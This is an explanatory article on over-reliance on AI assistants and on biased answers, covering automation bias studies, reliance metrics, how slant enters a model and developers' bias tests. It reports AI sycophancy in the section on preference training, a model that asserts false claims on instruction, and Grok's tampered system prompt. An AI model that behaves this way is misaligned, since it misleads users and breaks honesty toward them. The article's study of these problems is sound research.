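# Over-reliance on AI assistants and responsibility for biased answers

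## What over-reliance and biased answers are, and how they are measured

Over-reliance on AI means going along with a wrong or lopsided answer from an AI system when one could have noticed the fault or withheld judgment. Researchers have studied it since the 1990s, first among pilots and other operators of automated equipment, and now among users of AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, cite a 2025 study that put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 700 million and found that most messages were requests for information or practical guidance. Some questions have an answer that anyone can look up, but others concern policy, morals or personal life, where an answer can mislead without containing a false sentence.

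### A question about rent control

In an invented example, an employee in a city's housing department has to brief the council on rent control, the legal limits on what landlords may charge. She asks the AI assistant on the city's intranet what rent control does. Four of the answer's five paragraphs describe drawbacks: landlords put off repairs, owners sell flats instead of letting them, and builders start fewer projects. One sentence near the end mentions that sitting tenants can afford to stay. Every statement in the answer is true. She checks two of the figures, finds them correct, and uses the answer's outline for her briefing, which she titles "Limiting the side effects of rent control", and the council spends its meeting discussing those side effects.

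The employee is the user, the person who asks the question and acts on the answer or passes it on. One firm, the developer, trained the underlying language model. Another, the deployer, offers the assistant to the city, though in other cases one company does both. The deployer also wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives and users usually do not see. The employee got a slanted, or biased, answer, meaning one that favours a side or group by what it says, leaves out or emphasises, even if each statement is true. Framing is the choice of words, facts and alternatives used to present an issue. Much of the framing here comes from the words "side effects", which leave no obvious place to ask whether tenants' security justifies those effects. The employee deferred to the assistant, which can be wise or foolish, by adopting the outline in place of her own judgment.

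Anyone whose conduct helped bring about the slanted briefing is causally responsible for it, and that includes all three parties. A party is morally responsible if it deserves blame for the briefing or owes others an account of it, and legally responsible if a court or statute can hold it liable. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, observes that when outcomes depend on a system's contributions, it may become unclear how to attribute responsibility among developers, deployers and end users, and some philosophers suspect a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

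### False, slanted and unequal answers

People can check a false answer against the correct one. If the assistant had falsely stated that the city already caps rents, the employee could have found the error by checking the municipal code.

Unequal treatment of groups is harder to find. Suppose an assistant drafts replies to tenants' complaints and writes more curtly to tenants whose names suggest a particular ethnic origin. Each reply may look normal on its own. The difference shows when someone submits the same complaint twice, changing only the name, and compares the replies. Each reply can serve as the standard for the other because people broadly agree that the name should make no difference.

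There is no such standard for a slanted answer made of true statements. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes two philosophical accounts of bias. On the functional account, a bias is an assumption that does not come from the evidence and that narrows the possibilities to a manageable number. Such biases are not bad in themselves, and reasoning may be impossible without some of them. On the norm-theoretic account, a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm. Criticizing the rent-control answer as biased presupposes a norm, and there are several candidates. The answer could give each side equal space, or it could give each argument space in proportion to its support among economists or to the number of residents it affects. An answer that satisfies one of these norms may violate the others. An omission alone is weak evidence of bias,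 because any five-paragraph answer leaves out most of what there is to say. A researcher can pick a norm, count arguments for and against, and report a number, but readers who reject the norm have no reason to accept the number as a measure of bias.

### From cockpits to chatbots

Research on over-reliance began with systems whose errors were plain. Jovchevski and colleagues recount a 1992 flight-simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots did so, even though cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. Of those using a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake.

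Mosier and the psychologist Linda Skitka called the tendency automation bias and distinguished two kinds of error. An omission error occurs when people miss a problem because the aid failed to flag it. A commission error occurs when they follow a wrong directive without checking it, or despite contrary information. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored gauges and a map in a simplified flight task, some with an automated aid and some without. The aided students learned beforehand that the aid could err and that their instruments never did. They did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, against 0.18 for the unaided group, and followed 3.92 of its six wrong directives. They also rated the aid as less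 reliable than it was, so overestimating it cannot fully explain their errors. In the rent-control case, the employee makes something like an omission error, overlooking the tenants' side because the assistant hardly raised it. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts.

People can also rely on algorithms too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people forecast real outcomes, such as the success of business-school students, and then choose whether a human's forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Participants who had seen the model perform, and therefore err, chose it less often than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported that lay people give advice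 more weight when they believe it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. These results conflict less than the titles suggest, because Dietvorst and colleagues showed what happens after people see an algorithm err. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the control groups of that study, who had not seen the model err, chose it more often than the human.

Most of this research concerned systems that issue an alarm, a label or a number, whereas chatbots produce arguments over several turns and on almost any subject. Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* introduced the field's newest term, cognitive surrender, which means adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny.

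### Measuring reliance

People's reliance on a tool, which is behaviour, often differs from their trust in it, which is an attitude. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted the accuracy of tools that predict reoffending, yet preferred to use them because doing so lowered their own professional risk. A questionnaire about trust would not have shown this preference. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance as behaviour and found no consensus on how to measure it.

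Twenty of the 22 studies used a procedure borrowed from research on human advice, in which a participant answers, sees the assistant's advice, and answers again. The follow rate is the share of cases in which the participant's final answer matches the assistant's, and the override rate is the share in which it differs. The follow rate includes people who would have given the assistant's answer anyway, so some researchers count only those who switched to it.

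Researchers should measure how often people follow right advice separately from how often they follow wrong advice. Jones and colleagues had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with an assistant that was always right or always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the accurate assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Averaging the two assistants gives 44% with feedback and 43% without, which hides the fact that only participants who got feedback followed the accurate assistant more often than the inaccurate one.

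A combined score can also mislead because it can rise when people simply follow the AI more often. "Appropriate reliance" often means the share of cases in which people follow right advice or override wrong advice. Suppose an assistant is right 75% of the time and a user follows it in a fraction *f* of cases, chosen at random. The score is 0.75*f* + 0.25(1 − *f*), so it rises from 55% to 65% as *f* goes from 0.6 to 0.8, though the user has become no better at spotting errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an assistant of the same accuracy. Showing participants more detailed advice together with explanations raised appropriate reliance from 61.8% to 66.9%, but the groups differed in how often they followed the AI, not in how well they told good advice from bad.

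Recording the first answer as well allows a finer count. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses four outcomes, all from cases in which either the user's first answer or the advice was right, but not both:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
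| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |

When a user starts out wrong, gets wrong advice and stays wrong, the older method of measurement, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts this as over-reliance. The newer method excludes such cases because the advice may have had no effect.

Numerical answers allow for partial reliance. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

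weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Say the employee first guesses that a rent cap would help 40% of the city's tenants, the assistant puts the figure at 80%, and she settles on 70%. The weight is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.75: she moved three quarters of the way. Zero means that she ignored the advice, one that she adopted it whole. In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then saw the same estimate, 163 pounds, attributed either to an algorithm or to other people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the "algorithm" and 0.30 for the "people". Someone who gets an estimate from one randomly chosen person should generally average it with their own, which makes 0.5 a common benchmark, and by that standard even the first group moved too little. (The true figure was 164 pounds.)

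*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the ratio can fall below zero or rise above one, and that it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. For example, someone who moves from 79 to 82 after hearing 80 gets a weight of 3. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the revision made the estimate more accurate. The employee's revision cut her error from 35 points to 5 if the true share of tenants is 75%, but raised it from 5 points to 25 if the true share is 45%.

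None of these measures fits the briefing. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that measuring agreement and switching requires a known right answer and a single moment of decision, whereas a chatbot's user may keep a paragraph's topic, drop its conclusion and borrow its vocabulary. They suggest measuring how closely the final text resembles the assistant's, by sentence and by paragraph. That would detect the employee's use of the outline, but not whether she should have used it. They also propose judging reliance by outcomes, such as whether users achieved their goals. The rent-control case is awkward for this proposal because the employee got the finished document she wanted, while the harm fell on the council and on the residents whose interests the briefing never discussed.

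### When deference is reasonable

Following an assistant is often the best policy, even for someone who knows that it makes mistakes. Suppose a user alone would get 50 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and the assistant gets 90 right. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 50 questions, of which the assistant gets 45 right and the user five. A user who kept her own answer at every disagreement would therefore get 50 questions right, instead of the 90 she would get by always following the assistant.

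How many of the ten remaining errors count as over-reliance depends on the method. Traditionally, all ten do. If only the cases where the user abandoned a right answer count, there are five. But her own answers were no better than chance, so she had no way of knowing which five to keep. If a document on her desk had contradicted the assistant on two of the ten questions, those two errors would be over-reliance in the sense that matters for responsibility, because she could have caught them. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly compares people's decisions not with perfect ones but with the best possible combination of their own predictions and the AI's, and with using either alone.

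Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a system can be rational when it reliably outperforms people on tasks that they cannot verify, or would need unreasonably long to verify. They call deference automation bias only when contrary evidence was accessible, meaning that someone with the expertise the role requires could have recognised it. They treat failing to look for such evidence as a kind of negligence, and seeing it but following the system anyway as a different fault, because the person has ranked the system above evidence they already have. At the time, this second fault can be hard to distinguish from sensible deference. In a study they cite, 28 pathology experts made 560 AI-assisted estimates of tumour-cell percentages and replaced their own assessment with the AI's in 67 of them. Of these changes, 29 improved accuracy and 38 overturned evaluations that had been correct.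 A system's good general record also does not excuse deferring to it in every case. Their example is a loan officer who knows that a scoring system's data underrepresent gig workers but still defers to it about an applicant with irregular income.

The defence is much weaker on contested questions, because it relies on the 90% figure, and nobody can compute such a figure when there is no agreed correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about personal and moral advice, which may have no single objectively correct answer. Experience does not solve the problem, because, as Jones and colleagues note, feedback may never arrive on political matters that nobody decisively resolves. A record on factual questions is a poor substitute, since an assistant can get every fact about rent control right and still present mostly those that favour one side. Scattered factual errors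 may also partly cancel out over many briefings, whereas a consistent slant biases every briefing in the same direction.

The assistant may well know more than the employee about the empirical parts of her question, such as whether a rent cap reduces building, and deferring to it there could be sensible. But it has no track record on how much weight the council should give to fewer new flats against fewer evictions. She did not need to know the right balance to see that four paragraphs on one side and a sentence on the other called for a second question, such as what a tenants' association would want the briefing to include.

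## Where the slant in an answer comes from

Apart from chance, a language model's answer depends on the numerical weights fixed in training and the text the model receives when it answers. That text includes the user's question, usually a system prompt, and sometimes documents that other software has fetched. A slant can therefore enter at five points: the large body of text used first in training, the human preferences used afterwards, the system prompt, the fetched documents, and the wording of the question.

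### Training text

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes those models' training data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models. A model trained this way tends to continue a text the way similar texts continued. If most articles that mention rent control go on to mention neglected repairs, the model will tend to do so too, even if those articles are a poor sample of what economists or tenants think.

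The developer controls the mix of training text by choosing and filtering the sources. Website owners can change the mix a little by asking developers not to crawl their sites. Deployers and users can see almost none of this. They can't look up how many pages about rent control the model was trained on, or whether those pages were for or against it. Training on text from other models could also carry a slant from one developer's model into another's.

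### Training on preferences

A model that only continues text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on judgments of its answers. Typically, paid workers pick the better of two answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they picked. A developer can also write down the traits it wants and reward answers that come closer to them. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists several such traits, including answering so that nobody could tell whether the model is conservative or liberal. The developer controls this stage too. Outsiders can read the traits that Anthropic chose to publish, but they can't see the individual choices of the workers, whose tastes may also shape the model.

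Training on approval gives a reason to expect sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study published in *Science*, measured how common it is. They gave 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, three sets of prompts and counted how often the answers endorsed what the user had done or planned to do:

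- On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all of them posts on which the forum had ruled against the poster, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the act in 47% of cases.

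In the study's headline figure, models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This is the average of 48, 51 and 47 for the three sets, so it seems to be a gap in percentage points, with the human rate set at zero for the second and third sets. In the Reddit set, the human rate is zero because of how the researchers chose the posts. The advice requests allow a fairer comparison with people, and the gap there is about as large. But the rates cover only answers that explicitly endorsed or declined to endorse the action, which for the median model were 885 of the 3,027 answers to advice requests.

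Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dilemma from the forum and read either a flattering or a critical reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Participants rated the sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted the models that gave them more, and were more inclined to use those models again. The same answers also made participants surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. Requarth (2026) reports in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* that participants frequently described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If workers have the same tastes, training on their choices will reward flattery along with quality. Cheng and colleagues warn of this feedback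 loop, but their experiments measured what people prefer and did not trace how the 11 models became sycophantic.

### A lean that many models share

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* to measure which way models lean when nobody asks them to take a side. They took 1.77 million opening prompts that people had typed into chatbots and extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about ___". Then they put every issue into every template in three versions: neutral ("capitalism"), positive ("capitalism being good") and negative ("capitalism being bad"). This yields 2,490,576 prompts, of which they used about a quarter in their experiments.

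Another language model rated the answers on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con". The rent-control answer would count as "mostly con" because it mentions the tenants' side only briefly. One such answer could be an accident. Röttger and colleagues say a model has a clear tendency on an issue only when at least half of its answers across all the templates take the same stance.

They tested eight models in November 2024. Each had a clear tendency on more than 70% of the neutrally worded issues, though the tendency was often towards neutrality. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had a clear tendency on 180 issues and was consistently positive or negative on 111 of them. Some of those 111 were easy cases, such as domestic violence. The model nearly always wrote neutrally about the ethics of abortion, but it consistently favoured gender-inclusive language, which also divides Americans.

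The models were also very alike. Even the two least similar models differed by an average of only 0.02 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The models differed most clearly on Chinese politics. Qwen, the only model family tested from a Chinese developer, often wrote neutrally about China's internet restrictions and mostly favourably about its political system, while the others leaned negative.

For 20 of the issues, Röttger and colleagues compared the models with American voters who had answered questions on the website iSideWith. The models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of them. On some issues, the models went further than either party's voters. Democrats split almost evenly on the death penalty, for example, while every model opposed it. The voters were volunteers, and the 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole.

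When models from four organisations lean the same way, one company's instructions are unlikely to be the explanation. Overlapping training text is one plausible cause. Another is that developers reward similar qualities. A model may favour same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to encourage fairness and kindness, even if nobody chose that position. Röttger and colleagues mention this possibility, along with earlier work in which models trained to be truthful tended to lean left, but their data cannot establish the cause. Whatever the cause, a user who checks one assistant against another may get the same slant twice and mistake the agreement for confirmation.

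### The system prompt

The deployer's system prompt, which precedes every conversation, may set a tone, forbid subjects or prescribe how to treat them. Anthropic's own chat site uses one that tells Claude to be even-handed, and the company reports that system prompts can noticeably change how even-handed a model is. Businesses that build products on Claude do not have to keep that standard and may configure the model to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. A system prompt can make a mild request, such as putting the drawbacks first, but some go much further and call for falsehoods. According to the *System Card*, Mythos 5.1 follows instructions to assert false but seemingly harmless claims more often than other recent Claude models do.

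One such instruction came to light on 14 May 2025, when Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions, some of them about baseball, with remarks about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. The next day xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies and values. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

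The timing supports xAI's explanation of how this happened, because a slant from training would not have appeared overnight and vanished within hours. The public has only the company's word on who made the change and whether anyone had approved it. Users noticed the remarks because they appeared in answers to questions about sport. An instruction to begin every answer about housing with the costs of regulation would have attracted no attention, and most deployers do not publish their system prompts.

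### Retrieved sources

Many assistants search the web or a deployer's own files before they answer. The software turns the question into a search, selects some passages and adds them to the text that the model receives. The model then writes its answer largely from those passages, so if they all come from a landlords' association, even a faithful summary will be one-sided. The search engine that ranks the pages, the deployer that chooses the files, and anyone who publishes a page that ranks well all influence which passages the model receives. Even when an assistant lists its sources, the user can't see which pages the search passed over.

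AI assistants usually search the web to answer questions about current politics. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a trial with more than 600 questions about the US midterm elections, in which two Claude models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) presents the company's own bias test, which excludes web search because separate systems handle retrieval and the selection of sources. A good score on that test is therefore only weak evidence about how biased the same assistant's answers are after a search.

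### The wording of the question

A leading question is worded to suggest the answer the asker expects. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such wording changes a model's answers. Some prompts stated a belief, such as that abortion is totally justified, and others stated the opposite. Each of these prompts then asked a yes-or-no question, either whether abortion is totally justified or whether it is totally unjustified. A model that ignores the user's belief will agree with it half the time, so a higher rate of agreement shows that the belief had an effect.

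In one study, six models answered 160 prompts on ten topics, ten times each, and their answers shifted systematically towards the prompt's framing, even in factual domains such as mathematics and physics. Half of the prompts included an explicit instruction to look for reasons that supported or challenged the user's view, so some of this shift is the models following instructions. The prompts that only mentioned a belief are a better test of sycophancy.

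The wording of a question can slant the answer even when the user reveals no opinion. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) used a benchmark of questions that the accompanying text does not answer, such as which of two people was forgetful. The right reply is "unknown". Across eight fairly small open models, answers followed social stereotypes about twice as strongly when the question was negative as when it was neutral or positive. On a second benchmark, of open-ended prompts about stereotypes, the pattern reversed, and positive wording drew more harmful replies. The first benchmark has become too easy for the strongest models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave the right reply to all the unanswerable questions, so the benchmark cannot be used to measure the effect of wording on that model.

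The question is the only input the user both writes and sees, but she may not notice the assumption in it. Earlier messages can also influence the answer, because the model usually receives the whole conversation each time it answers.

### The developers' tests and what they count as neutral

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in the autumn of 2025. A presidential order that July had already made neutrality a condition for federal purchases of language models, and Fortune (2025) was reporting on the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI".

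OpenAI's test has about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. An OpenAI model grades the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, and checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged prompts produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal prompts produced the most.

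OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics. In the chat logs that Röttger and colleagues used, roughly 2% of opening prompts were about political issues. If ChatGPT's traffic is similar, up to 0.5% of its answers on political issues could show signs of bias, which is still low but fifty times the published figure.

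Anthropic's test works with pairs. The model receives two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, for example to argue for the Democratic and for the Republican approach to healthcare, and a Claude model grades whether both answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. There are 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. The results for six models were:

| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt during the test |
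|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Its own |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Its own |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Its own |

Small differences in this table mean little because only some models ran with a system prompt, and Claude's included instructions to behave in the way the test rewards. Anthropic has since repeated the test on newer models, reporting 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026. In September, Mythos 5.1 reached 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, mainly because it treated the two sides more equally when asked for humorous political stories or for persuasion.

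The choice of grader has some effect on the results, but less than one might fear. GPT-5 agreed with the Claude grader on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

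The harder dispute is about the standard for judging bias. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objected that OpenAI never defines what it means by bias. In practice, the standard is a set of example answers that the company wrote to illustrate its guidelines. The news site The Decoder noted that it applies mainly to the English language and American politics. Anthropic concedes that political bias has no agreed definition.

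A model can also treat opposing requests equally and still lean to one side. It could write equally good essays for and against rent control, earn full marks on such pairs, and still give the city employee a one-sided answer when she asks a neutral question. IssueBench's neutral prompts would reveal that lean, and OpenAI's check for one-sided coverage might too. The tests also differ on caveats. Anthropic reports acknowledging the other side as a sign of balance, but Röttger and colleagues treat it as a mild distortion when the user asked for only one side.

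Another approach is to ask readers to judge the slant. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in how popular models discussed contentious topics. Because both groups saw it, the finding is hard to dismiss as partisan grievance. But readers are not reliable judges of answers that favour their own side, since participants in the *Science* study described flattering models as objective.

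### Five routes to the same briefing

Any of the five points could have produced the answer about rent control. The model may have learned from commentary that dwells on the drawbacks of rent control. The workers who compared answers may have preferred ones that sounded like an economics textbook. The deployer, which might also sell software to property managers, may have told the assistant to stress the effects of regulation on investment. The city's document store may contain three submissions from landlords and none from tenants. Or the employee may have asked the assistant to help her answer landlords' complaints an hour earlier in the same conversation.

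She could look for the cause by asking again in a fresh conversation, without the earlier messages. If the slant disappeared, those messages would be the likely cause, though answers also vary by chance. If it stayed, the other four explanations would remain. She could also ask a second assistant. A more balanced answer would suggest that the slant came from the first assistant's model, instructions or documents, without showing which. If the second assistant gave the same answer, both models could share a lean, or the evidence might point that way. Asking the assistant to explain its emphasis helps little, because the explanation comes from the same model under the same instructions.

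The deployer is better placed to find the source of the slant because it can run the question again without the system prompt, and then without the documents, and compare the answers. If the slant remains after both changes, it probably comes from training, which only the developer can examine. But the developer may never have seen the city's files. The employee has only her question, the answer and perhaps a list of links, and she has little reason to look for a slant because both figures she checked were correct.

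## Why users accept wrong answers

The employee who wrote the rent-control briefing chose to ask the assistant. She treated its reply as an answer, though she could have told the council that she did not know enough yet. She checked only two figures, and she kept the outline. Researchers have run experiments on each of these decisions, mostly with false answers instead of slanted ones, because false answers are easier to score.

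### Whether to ask

Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, from January 2026, reports three experiments with 1,372 people who could consult an AI assistant. They solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the original test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each puzzle came with a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions, chosen at random for each puzzle, made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

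In the first experiment, 238 people had the chat window and 121 did not. Those who had it used it on a little over half of the puzzles. People who trusted AI more asked more often, and people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, asked less. Time pressure made little difference in the second experiment, where participants with 30 seconds per puzzle asked on 50% of them and participants without a limit asked on 54%. About a third of these participants asked once or never.

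People consult an AI assistant far more often when they can't work out the answer themselves. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. Participants who had an assistant consulted it on about five of the six. For someone with no training in housing economics, a question about rent control is probably more like the turtle question than the bat-and-ball problem, because they can't work out the answer themselves.

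The decision to ask is also becoming less important, since search engines and office software now show unrequested AI answers. In their last experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues displayed the advice automatically, and it affected participants about as much as advice participants had asked for.

### Whether to answer at all

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 participants to measure how often people say they don't know an answer. They asked about film details too minor to appear in much online text, and chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got them wrong almost every time. Participants could always leave a question blank or write "I don't know". In three of the experiments, some participants also gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer.

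| Experiment | Advice | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, live | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | On request, recorded | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | On request, recorded | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | On request, recorded | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | Shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

The drop is large in every row. Rates in experiment 2 were low even without AI, perhaps because having to state their confidence after each question encouraged participants to guess. Their confidence averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it when no money was involved.

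The AI's advice gave an answer to people who would otherwise have said "I don't know", but it must also have led some people to give up correct answers that they knew or would have guessed. Across the experiments with both unpaid and paid conditions, unpaid participants got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it.

Money helped a little, leading participants with an assistant to consult it less and answer more accurately. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken money's effect on people's willingness to decline to answer, but they found no sign of this. Money raised that willingness by a few points with or without AI, so a wide gap remained between the two groups. The average results of experiment 2 imply that paid participants, who could have avoided any loss by leaving all six questions blank, lost about 8 cents without AI and about 38 cents with it.

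Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that participants could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, since the tool was nearly always wrong. But the participants did not know that, and someone who has found assistants right most of the time has a reason to expect a right answer about a film, too. The experiments show that deferring led people to wrong answers, but not that it was unreasonable given the evidence they had. The researchers say that nobody has yet tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct.

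The employee would have had to decide whether to leave a question open. In a briefing to a council, an employee can write that the effect on new building depends on how the city designs the cap. Such a sentence may seem unnecessary to an employee whose assistant has supplied five finished paragraphs, though none of these experiments tested that.

### Whether to check

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes an experiment on whether people check an assistant's answers when doing so takes a few clicks. The 199 participants each received six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. Each question came with an answer and links from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which was right on three questions and wrong on three. Participants could click a button to open Google's search results or use any other source,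 and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Most participants checked either all of the chatbot's answers or none of them. Eighty-two visited ordinary websites, not AI tools, for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Whether an answer was right or wrong made no detectable difference to whether people checked it. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, but participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so some may have reported low trust because their checks had turned up errors. People also visited more websites when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but the same belief led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

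Visiting more websites did not predict accuracy. The choice of questions may partly explain this, because Yazan and colleagues took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results. One question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The intended answer was 2009, in France, but the chatbot sometimes said 2000, the year Estonia gave internet access a legal basis without calling it a human right. Someone looking for a page that agreed with the chatbot could easily find one. Many participants said they looked for agreement between sources, and they always saw the chatbot's answer first.

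Participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate on average. But individual participants were no more accurate on questions where they consulted more of these tools than usual, so the difference may be due to the kind of person who uses several tools rather than to the tools themselves.

The experiment also compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Half of the participants got each version. Warmth did not change how often people checked. It roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with a wrong answer, but this was one of many effects tested and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.03). The estimate for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance, so warmth may make people agree more in general, although Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect was significant only for wrong answers.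 Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy.

Hardly anyone used the links the chatbot supplied, which made up 1% of the ordinary web pages visited. Another user study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), found low interest in references across several assistants. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but people hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Most participants were still satisfied with the answers, including answers from assistants with less accurate references. Participants in both studies had no use for the answers afterwards, so people who need the information may click more or less often.

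A link may reassure readers who never open it, even though it gives them no evidence that the answer is right. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that six models, when asked to cite their sources, gave at least one link in 85% to 98% of answers, depending on the model. It also cites earlier research in which the linked pages often did not support the claims.

This kind of checking is also poorly suited to catching slanted answers. The employee could have opened every link and confirmed every sentence in the answer without learning what it left out.

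### Whether to override

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the assistant gave its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. Some of them would have given the same wrong answer on their own, because the planted error was the answer that comes to mind first. The group without an assistant got 45.8% of the puzzles right.

The change in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Participants with an assistant got 71.0% of puzzles right when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, which is 25 points above and 14 points below the group without one (the abstract gives 15 for the loss). These averages include puzzles on which people did not consult the assistant. For every 100 puzzles on which it was wrong, participants consulted it on about 53, followed it on about 42, and got about 14 more wrong than the group without one. So on balance,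 people lost about one right answer for every three times they followed wrong advice.

Consulting the assistant was still reasonable, because participants who had it averaged 51% correct, against 46% for those without, even though it was wrong half the time. If the gain from its right answers and the loss from its wrong ones stayed the same at other error rates, having the assistant would improve accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. But people did not seem to notice when it was wrong. Their confidence in their answers averaged 77 out of 100, against 65 for those without an assistant, and those who had encountered more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

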